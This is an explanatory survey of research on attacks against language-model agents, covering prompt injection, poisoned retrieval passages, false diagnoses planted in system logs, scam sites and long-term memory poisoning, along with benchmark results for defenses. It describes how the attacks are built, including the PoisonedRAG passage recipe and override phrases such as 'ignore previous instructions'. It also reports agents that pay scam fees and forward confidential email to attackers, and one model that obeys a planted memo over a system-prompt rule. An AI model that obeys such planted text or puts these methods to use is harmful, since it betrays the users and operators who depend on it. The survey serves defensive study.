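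They argue that the attacks are too weak and that the scoring is also flawed. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker. One Slack task counts as complete only if the recipient has exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and then a second one fails. Fixing problems like these raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. A flaw in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a larger effect. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. Removing this step cut the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.3%.

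Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own defense in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The standard attack never got past the Sanitizer. Templates that disguised the command as ordinary, trustworthy metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model with information about the defense and ten rounds to revise its text succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a similar defense that uses a model to find and delete injections, failed in 75.5% of cases. The "perfect security" the paper reports for the Sanitizer therefore holds only for the attacks that came with the benchmarks.

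### How the defenses work

Most defenses against planted commands are meant to restore the distinction between the user's words and everyone else's by training the model, changing the prompt, screening retrieved text, or limiting what the agent can do after reading it.

Three methods train models to resist planted instructions. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy method uses conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked source. StruQ separates the request from the data with special tokens, which it strips out of incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains planted commands and the correct answer ignores them. SecAlign gives the model two answers to an input containing a planted command, and trains it to prefer the answer that does what the user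 asked over the one that obeys the command.

This training holds up well against familiar attacks. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, and found that the handwritten templates failed completely, but their learned attack succeeded 21.9% of the time. SecAlign did better than CounterSteer on changed values. In Russinovich's search, SecAlign failed in only 1 of the 18 cases, though its training had included the same families of wording.

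Spotlighting puts special characters around tool outputs, with an instruction to the model to treat everything inside them as data. Another defense repeats the user's request after the tool output, so that it is the most recent instruction in the context. Both add little overhead and work with any model but, like role labels, they only add tokens to the same sequence as the tool output.

Detectors such as PIGuard are usually small classifiers trained on examples of injections, although the Sanitizer does much the same job with a general language model.

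With **fixed plans and tool policies**, the agent decides what it may do before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In AgentDojo's tool filter, the model first picks the tools the user's request requires, and the software disables the rest. An agent summarizing an inbox would have no tool for sending email, even if an email contained instructions to send one. A stricter design fixes the whole sequence of calls in advance. Neither approach helps if the user's task needs the same tool the attacker wants to use, such as a money transfer tool for paying a bill. Systems such as CaMeL therefore also restrict which values a tool call may contain.

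Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several of these on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 71.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 73.1% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% |

How much utility an agent loses with a tool filter depends heavily on the set-up, and the loss can be larger than the table shows. In Russinovich's tests on gpt-oss-20b, a tool filter stopped every attack but left the agent with only 10.9% of its normal utility.

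Adaptive attacks also change how the defenses rank. Russinovich found that defenses based on marking or reminders failed against the AutoDojo attacker. The detector PromptGuard-2 had cut the success rate of fixed attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 48.3% to 20.5% without reducing utility, but against AutoDojo it did hardly better than no defense. Stricter detectors blocked more attacks, but agents using them completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

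### Robustness in late 2026

The newest models resist known attacks far better than GPT-4o did. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, built a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from competition entries that worked on many different models. The attacks cover coding, general tool use, and operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The benchmark versions and the safeguards switched on during testing differed slightly between the two companies' tests, so small differences between their results mean little.

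OpenAI's own tests show a similar improvement. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of attacks in which a user tried to override the developer's instructions. Both of Astra's figures come from attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models against injection, which may partly explain why they look better than the Gray Swan result. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored near the maximum on them.

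Models seem to be worse at ranking a tool result below the user than at ranking the user below the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The two sets used different attacks, so part of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty. But an agent also has reason to pay close attention to a tool result, because it needs the contents to finish the task.

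Google has been less specific. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended continuous testing with adaptive attacks and several layers of defense. But when Google released Gemini 3, it described stronger resistance to injection without giving a number, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*.

Anthropic warns in its card that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security, and its coding results support this. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 5 had done worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark, but here the attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against it, and at least once in 27 scenarios.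 Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it succeeded in only 7 scenarios. Fable 5.1 may have done poorly partly because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a safety classifier blocks a request, and the attacker had trained against older models.

These tests are harsher than most real attacks. A real attacker rarely gets to practice on the exact scenario, and 200 attempts on one target would risk discovery. But someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand attempts while targeting each person only once.

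Anthropic also ran the attacks with its injection probes switched on, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 fell to 2.05%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 31 to 18. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

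1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

and the attacker would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. In fact, 22 of them withstood all 200 attempts, so the remaining weakness is concentrated in particular situations. An average success rate hides this, and a company that deploys an agent in one of the weak situations faces a much higher risk than 2%. The probes also look for text that resembles an instruction, and a false account number on a bill doesn't resemble one.

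## How do planted facts turn the user's own task against the user?

Researchers first measured the effect of planted facts in question answering, where a false document leads only to a false answer.

### Two conditions for a false answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked systems that search a document collection and answer questions from what they find. The attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few passages to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia, but can't read the collection or query the model that writes the answers.

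A planted passage P has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that P ranks among the k passages that the retriever returns for the question Q. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when P is its only context. These can conflict, since a passage that just repeats the question will rank highly but supports no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text:

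P = S ⊕ I

A language model writes I, a text of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. The attacker tests I on a model and asks for a new version if the model doesn't give the false answer. Getting a version that works takes one to three tries on average. S makes the whole passage resemble the question Q. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses Q as S. One who has the retriever's internal weights can search for the S that maximizes the similarity score sim(Q, S ⊕ I).

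They planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The retriever returned five passages per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. The experiment also included texts that met only one of the conditions reliably:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
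| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question plus the false statement | 96% | 97% |

Knowing the retriever's weights didn't raise the success rate, which was again 97%. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the false statement alone ranked highly enough for the attack to succeed every time.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and the set-up favored the attacker. Nearly all the text given to the model was false, and the prompt included an instruction to answer from that text, so even a model that could otherwise name the head of OpenAI could answer Tim Cook. Five planted passages that agree also look like five sources. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this false agreement manufactured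 consensus. Its example is a seller whose software agents bid and comment on an item until a real buyer concludes that it must be valuable.

The attack was weaker against an agent that chose its own searches, but it still succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on three sets of questions.

Later experiments support the idea that a false passage has to be relevant to the question to mislead an agent. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant false passages changed it by 6 points or less in all but one case. The rhetorical style of the passage made little difference.

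Planted facts seem to work best when they arrive late in a task, unlike planted instructions, which Wen and colleagues found worked best when they arrived with the first tool call. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that gather sources and write up conclusions. The agents adopted false conclusions about 65% of the time whether the misleading material was near the top or the bottom of the search results, and 77% to 94% of the time when it arrived just before they wrote their conclusions. This may be because a late instruction has few remaining steps to influence, while a late falsehood leaves the agent little time to find contrary evidence. That is only a guess, though, because the two studies used very different agents and tasks.

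### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

An agent that believes a false answer may act on it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) classifies data injection by how the attacker's content affects the agent's behavior.

Unsafe data flow occurs when planted content ends up in a tool call's arguments or in the final answer. For example, a user asks an agent to search for news and email a summary to someone. If the search returns an attacker's article, the email may contain a false story or a phishing link. The agent has taken the right steps in the right order but sent the wrong content. The same kind of failure occurs when an agent copies a thief's account number from a bill into a payment.

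In unsafe control flow, the content determines what the agent does next. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The search returns a helpful-looking guide that an attacker wrote, and its commands download and run a malicious program. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection because the attacker doesn't have to get the agent to treat data as instructions when the user has already asked it to follow the guide. The agent's mistake is a false belief about who wrote the text, as with the forged maintainer's comment that Choi and colleagues describe.

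The same false fact can cause either kind of failure. If the user wants a report on laptop prices, a false price of $400 makes the report wrong. If the user has told the agent to buy a laptop as soon as the price falls below $500, the same $400 triggers a purchase.

### A false diagnosis in the system logs

Many companies use agents to investigate outages. These agents read telemetry (the logs and measurements that software produces as it runs) and then propose or carry out a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that an outsider with no access to the company's systems can plant a false diagnosis in the telemetry.

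The attacker sends the company's website requests that are bound to fail, such as a request to follow a user who doesn't exist. In place of the username, the attacker writes an explanation for the errors and a suggested repair. The website records each failed request in its error log, including the attacker's text. Enough failures trigger an alert, which starts the agent. The agent reads the log, finds what looks like a diagnosis, and proposes the attacker's repair.

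Pasquini and colleagues tested three harmful repairs: installing software from an attacker's source, downgrading to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They combined these with three test applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. Another language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 runs they checked by hand.

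In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the company's web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. Outsiders don't normally know that detail, so it would have made the false diagnosis more convincing to a human engineer reviewing the proposal.

The researchers then kept the delivery method and the requested repairs, but replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt-injection phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. They tried each phrase three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and in 53.6% of cases the agent identified the text as malicious. This is a rare direct comparison of a belief attack with a goal attack, but it isn't entirely fair. The standard phrases were well known, and model developers train against them, while the false diagnosis was tailored to the application. The successful text also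 worded the repair as a command, so it wasn't purely factual. The agent followed the command because the repair appeared to solve the problem it was already working on.

The proposed fix, AIOpsShield, removes text written by website visitors from the logs, since an agent rarely needs it to diagnose an outage. Before deployment, the defender sends the application many requests containing a unique marker and notes every log field where the marker appears. The software then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12" before the agent reads the logs. All the attacks failed with AIOpsShield in place. Agents completed 17 of 36 ordinary runs with it and 18 of 36 without it.

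The fix works only if the defender finds every field an outsider can write to, and it doesn't cover information that reaches the agent by other routes. It also suits this job unusually well, whereas a bill-paying agent needs the account number even though an outsider wrote it.

### Product claims, fake reviews and scam sites

Shopping agents also have to read what sellers write. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which everything in the seller's listing is true. The seller states that a product contains no "blizyester", a substance that doesn't exist. An agent that doesn't recognize the word searches for it and finds only the attacker's planted pages, which link it to serious illness. To protect the user, the agent then prefers the one product advertised as free of it.

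They tested this with real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes. In each of 250 trials per model and category, the model ranked seven listings, one of which contained such a claim, and the researchers measured how often that listing reached the top two. The claim alone had almost no effect. When a simulated search tool also returned the planted warning, the listing rose in most categories for the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4, the Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it tended to do no better than without the claim, and sometimes did worse.

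The simulated search always returned the warning. A real search might not, but it is more likely to if the word is made up, because no genuine pages compete for that word. In a separate test, the Claude models also regularly chose to search for the unfamiliar word.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied falsehoods that criminals had written to deceive people. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings and investment platforms, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Each site showed at least one sign of fraud before the final payment or disclosure. Agents running on six recent models still completed that final step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. They proceeded in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

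The invented reviews, trust seals and team pages don't seem to have helped deceive the agents. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the share of agents deceived rose by 5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the effect is real, the fakes may have helped some agents detect the deception.

In 45% of successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit that was payable to a private owner and, according to the site, wouldn't count toward the rent, but then paid it. Of the 354 deceived agents that expressed concern, 317 gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any fee below it. These agents had often understood the site's terms correctly but were wrong about what the user had agreed to.

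The true risk could be higher or lower than these rates. For about half of the sites, the researchers added the warning sign themselves because the surviving copy didn't show one, so real scams may be harder to spot. But each test began with the agent already on the scam site, which a real agent might never have reached.

### Which facts a model can check

A model can compare a claim about the world with what it learned in training. For example, the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI conflicts with a lot of training text about both companies, so a model has reason to doubt it, at least if its instructions let it use its own knowledge.

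This check gets weaker as facts get newer. Davidson and colleagues asked models to rate how real various concepts seemed from their names alone. The table shows their AUROC scores for telling real concepts from made-up ones, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Real concepts from before 2023 | From 2023 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
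| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Training data for most of these models ended between January 2025 and January 2026, so they couldn't have learned about the newest concepts. An agent that refused to believe in anything unfamiliar would also reject real discoveries, products and laws.

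Private facts are even harder to check. Training data normally doesn't include what a user owes a plumber, which refund policy a marketplace adopted last week, or whether a manager approved a purchase this morning, so a false value for any of these looks just like a true one. In the marketplace dispute, nothing the model learned in training could show that a refund of $1,074.99 was wrong.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how agents cope without knowledge from training. They generated four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions about invented people, companies and events. They removed any question that GPT-5 could answer in at least two of four attempts without searching. When they placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

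The agents could have found the right answer. Several independent articles supported it, usually only one contradicted it, and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. But they rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. So they failed partly because they used the available evidence poorly, not only because they lacked background knowledge. Shah and Ozgur didn't test the same agents on comparable falsehoods about the real world, so their experiment doesn't show how much knowledge from training would have helped.

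An agent can check some private facts by testing them. The agents that read the poisoned logs could run commands on the system, so they could have investigated whether the web server's version was causing the errors. In the run described above, the agent looked up the version but used it to add detail to the attacker's explanation.

### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models are better at resisting a falsehood that contains something odd. The planted log entries had usernames that explained how to repair a server, which usernames don't normally do. The attack succeeded in 84% of runs against GPT-4.1, compared with 96% against the older GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1 being better at noticing such inconsistencies. In the more sophisticated of the two agent designs, the attack still succeeded against GPT-4.1 82% of the time. Both models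 are now well behind the best available, so newer models may do considerably better on the same logs.

More capable agents can also be more exposed to the attack. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, each company's stronger models were more likely to look up the made-up word, as a careful shopper would, and so more likely to find the planted warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better than smaller models from the same companies at telling real concepts from fake ones, but the attack still worked on them in most categories.

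An agent that can recognize a falsehood won't necessarily act on that ability. When Davidson and colleagues asked models directly whether the made-up concepts and warnings were real, most identified nearly all of them as fake. But while ranking products, they almost never pointed out the manipulation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the warning fabricated and still promoted the product.

The results were similar for scam sites. When asked whether a site was a scam, the six models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. Models' scores on this test didn't predict which were safest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified 98% of the scams when asked but fell for 35% of them while working, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 identified only 88% and fell for 18%. Wu and colleagues also tested three models with a one-sentence warning in the user's request that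 some sites might be scams. The warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points, but it also lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points.

A warning like this helps when the page already contains evidence of fraud, but it doesn't help an agent determine whether a plausible account number is the right one. The agent needs a second source to check that, and so far agents seldom look for one. A scam succeeded in 492 runs, and in only 13 of those the agent opened the site's reviews, terms, contact or "About" page after seeing the main warning sign. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

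## What happens when planted text is saved in the agent's memory?

Planted text that an agent saves in long-term memory can mislead it in later sessions. Without such memory, a scam page can mislead the agent only while the page is in its context, which the software discards when the session ends. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells agents to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification, the second login check that many websites require. An agent that saves this as a preference will skip the check in later sessions, even though the page is no longer in its context and the attacker has done nothing more.

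### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

For the attack to work, the agent has to write the planted text to memory, retrieve it in a later session, and use it when deciding what to do. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. In the first session, the input U consists of the user's request and a document, and a memory writer W decides what to add to the store M:

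M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The writer may be the model itself, calling a tool that saves notes, or separate software that watches the conversation. In a later session with a new input U′, a retriever R selects some of the stored notes, and the model G produces its response:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only the document in U and never sees the agent's memory store or the later request. If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time.

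Improving an attack at one stage can weaken it at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks on four memory systems. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to retrieve reduced the share that survived being written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory writer, the component that saves text, also summarizes and rephrases it, which can remove words the retriever would have matched. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when the researchers put the original text straight into the store, but 77.9% of the time after a memory writer processed it.

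Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out, so the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds sets of steps, often called skills, which the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up.

An agent may write to memory because it has read an instruction to do so. It may also save a planted fact that comes with no such instruction. Its system prompt may include a general instruction to keep any useful information, its software may condense a long context into notes, or it may turn a task it has just completed into a skill.

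### When a belief about the user works as a goal

The note about two-factor verification is a false statement about the user, so by its wording it is a belief attack. In practice it works much like a planted goal, because an agent tries to do what its user wants, and a false belief about what the user wants changes which outcomes it pursues. The note continues to have this effect in every later session where the agent has to log in somewhere.

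Such a belief is hard to correct. The agent in the refund dispute could check the order record, but an agent with a false note about the user's preferences has no similar record to check, because its memory is where it looks up what the user prefers. The user could correct the note but may not know it exists.

Saving the text also tends to hide who wrote it. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where a saved note came from. HERMES, one of the two agents they tested, copies its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of each session, so planted text can move from a tool result to the highest-priority part of the context.

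An attack can switch between steering beliefs and steering goals from one stage to the next. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, the document contains a command to save a note, the note is a false fact about the user, and the agent later behaves as if it had been given a planted goal. Experience memory can also combine the two. A false record of a successful task is a claim about the past, but an agent that imitates the record adopts the attacker's way of choosing what to do. With procedural memory, the agent itself may write the attacker's step into a skill and later follow it as its own procedure.

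Some stored falsehoods remain ordinary beliefs. In another of Dash and colleagues' examples, a planted document describes re-entering a password on a particular site as standard procedure for staying connected to Wi-Fi. This stored claim matters only when the user needs help with the network, and the agent could check it against the real network policy.

### Attempts on real products

Companies have already tried to plant memories in ordinary people's assistants. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) describes website buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt written by the website. The prompt includes a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but it counted attempts, so the figures don't show how often an assistant saved the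 text. An instruction to trust the company plants a belief and one to recommend it first plants a goal, but someone asking for product advice could get the same answer from either. The planted text arrives in place of the user's own request, so a defense that only screens tool results would miss it.

Researchers have also demonstrated memory attacks on commercial products. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service whose agents can retain information between sessions. In *Breaking AI Agents*, Chen and Lu (2025) presented an attack on the same service. They got an agent to reveal what it could do and which tools it had, then exploited those tools and planted a memory that made the agent keep leaking data. Dash and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack on Google's Gemini by the security researcher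 Johann Rehberger.

OWASP's list of agent risks has separate categories for "Memory & Context Poisoning" and goal hijacking. The memory category covers corrupting information that an agent stores and reuses, whether the planted text is an instruction or a false fact. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, also has an entry for memory poisoning, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*.

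### Commands and facts in MPBench

Dash and colleagues released the benchmark MPBench in June 2026. It has 3,240 attack cases across seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running code. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task that involves reading planted text. The researchers then check whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's message, verbatim or paraphrased. If it does, they start a new session with a related request and check whether the message affects what the agent does. A language model judges both steps, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

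The tests ran six classes of attack against two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In the table, "used" means the share of saved messages that influenced the later session.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
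| A message repeated so that it survives when the software condenses the context | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| A fabricated fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| A false record of a successful task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A task that leads the agent to create a harmful skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

OpenClaw rarely saved fabricated facts, while HERMES saved them more often than it followed plain commands to save something. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep and condenses its notes after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its notes automatically, whereas OpenClaw loads a note only if the model searches its memory.

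The ranking changes when the two stages, saving and use, are combined. On HERMES, a plain command was both saved and used in about 37% of cases (0.4267 × 0.8633), compared with 27% for a fabricated fact. On OpenClaw, the rates were about 8% and 0.5%, respectively. HERMES saved fabricated facts more often than plain commands but used them less often once they were saved.

These results come from only one model, and others might behave differently. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text in a block labeled as untrusted outside data, rather than through a tool call. The label may have made the agent more cautious than it would be in normal use.

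### What detectors catch before the text is saved

Dash and colleagues also ran four detectors on the planted text. They grouped the attacks by whether the text contained an obvious sign of manipulation. They classed commands and repeated messages as having one, but not fabricated facts, false task records or harmful skills. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors using memory attacks.

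| Detector | Caught, obvious sign | Caught, no obvious sign | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

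All the original detectors did much worse when the text had no obvious sign of manipulation. Retraining helped PIGuard and CommandSans with these attacks, but both still caught fewer than half of them. Adapting PromptArmor didn't help. Dash and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the text, because a plausible network policy looks the same whether it is real or invented.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found an even larger gap in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, where they emailed planted text to office assistants. In one of their examples, an email tells the assistant that a colleague has a new address, and the next message meant for that colleague goes to the attacker. They wrote each attack in two versions, one that gave commands and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor's method, run with a GPT model, caught 85% of the commanding versions but only 6%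 of the others. DataFilter caught no attacks of either kind.

The assistants saved about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%. Polite wording made the attacks only slightly less successful, except when an attack required the assistant to exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending an email without review. In those cases, the assistants were more likely to treat a polite request as optional.

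How an agent interprets its memories also mattered. ExpeL, which stores records of past attempts, was the least vulnerable of the five agent designs, acting on 28% to 63% of the planted messages depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL treats memories as examples rather than established facts. But ExpeL was especially weak against planted commands, obeying a standard AgentDojo injection 92% of the time, while most of the other designs almost never did.

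Torres and colleagues also built a defense that judges each note before the agent saves it. The strictest version scores seven properties, including where the note came from, whether it contains instructions and whether it could change the agent's behavior. It admitted about 15% of the planted messages with three of the four models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Checking notes again when the agent retrieved them lowered the average attack success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents' ordinary performance hardly changed. The attackers didn't know about the defense, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

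### False memories about the user

Pulipaka and colleagues studied "sleeper memories", fabricated notes about the user that have no effect until a later request makes them relevant. Their data set pairs documents with 700 planted statements. Of these, 500 concern the assistant's conversation, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The other 200 concern its actions, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

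A language model wrote and revised a reusable template for getting assistants to save such statements, while a second model explained why earlier versions had failed. The table shows how often each assistant saved the statement when it controlled its own memory, and how often a saved statement affected a later request on a related topic once it was in the context.

| Model | Conversation: saved | Conversation: used | Actions: saved | Actions: used |
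|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save false statements about actions, but it acted on them 60% of the time when they were already in its memory. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

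How much a model saves also depends on the software around it. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything when documents and memory tools were set up as in OpenAI's products, and much less in set-ups modeled on Anthropic's and Google's. The researchers also took some attacks that had succeeded in testing and tried them on the real web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted statement in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These figures show that the attacks carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work.

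The planted memories had far less effect on unrelated requests. Assistants used the statements about conversation in 0% to 6% of unrelated requests and the statements about actions in 6% to 17%, even when the note was in their context. A sleeper memory thus affects a narrower range of tasks than a planted command that takes over whatever the agent is doing. Pulipaka and colleagues think it works best when it looks like useful background for the task, because the agent can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked.

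A system prompt warning against saving memories from outside content worked well for some models. An automatically refined warning reduced the share of conversation statements that Kimi saved to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when the attacker could see the warning and rewrite the attack template. The same warning kept Claude and Gemini at 0% even against the rewritten attack.

### Rules that wait for an opportunity

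An agent can store a harmful rule for a long time without showing it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a fake compliance memo saying that the company must forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor. The agent saved the rule in one session, did unrelated work in the next two, and was then asked to draft an email about a confidential project. Leong tested 29 hosted versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in October 2026. Seven sent the document to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another 11 did so in some runs.

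GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, mostly because the user had asked only for a draft and they sent almost no email of any kind. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 forwarded the email to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

The memo is a false claim about company policy, but some models followed it over direct instructions. In a separate test on nine open models, Leong added a system prompt rule against emailing any address the user hadn't supplied in the current session. Seven still emailed the attacker in every run. Leong couldn't reproduce the other two models' results in a different computing environment.

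Removing the tool for recalling saved facts stopped the attack on those seven models. In further tests, however, some other models found the original memo again in the document collection and followed it. Deleting a bad memory may therefore do little if its source is still available. The test setup also made the attack easier, because the user had asked the agent to look for compliance rules and save them, and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious.

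### How a planted memory persists and spreads

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) followed planted text over much longer periods. The benchmark joins AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing after that. The text contains a command, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a particular hotel, so the experiment mainly concerns planted goals.

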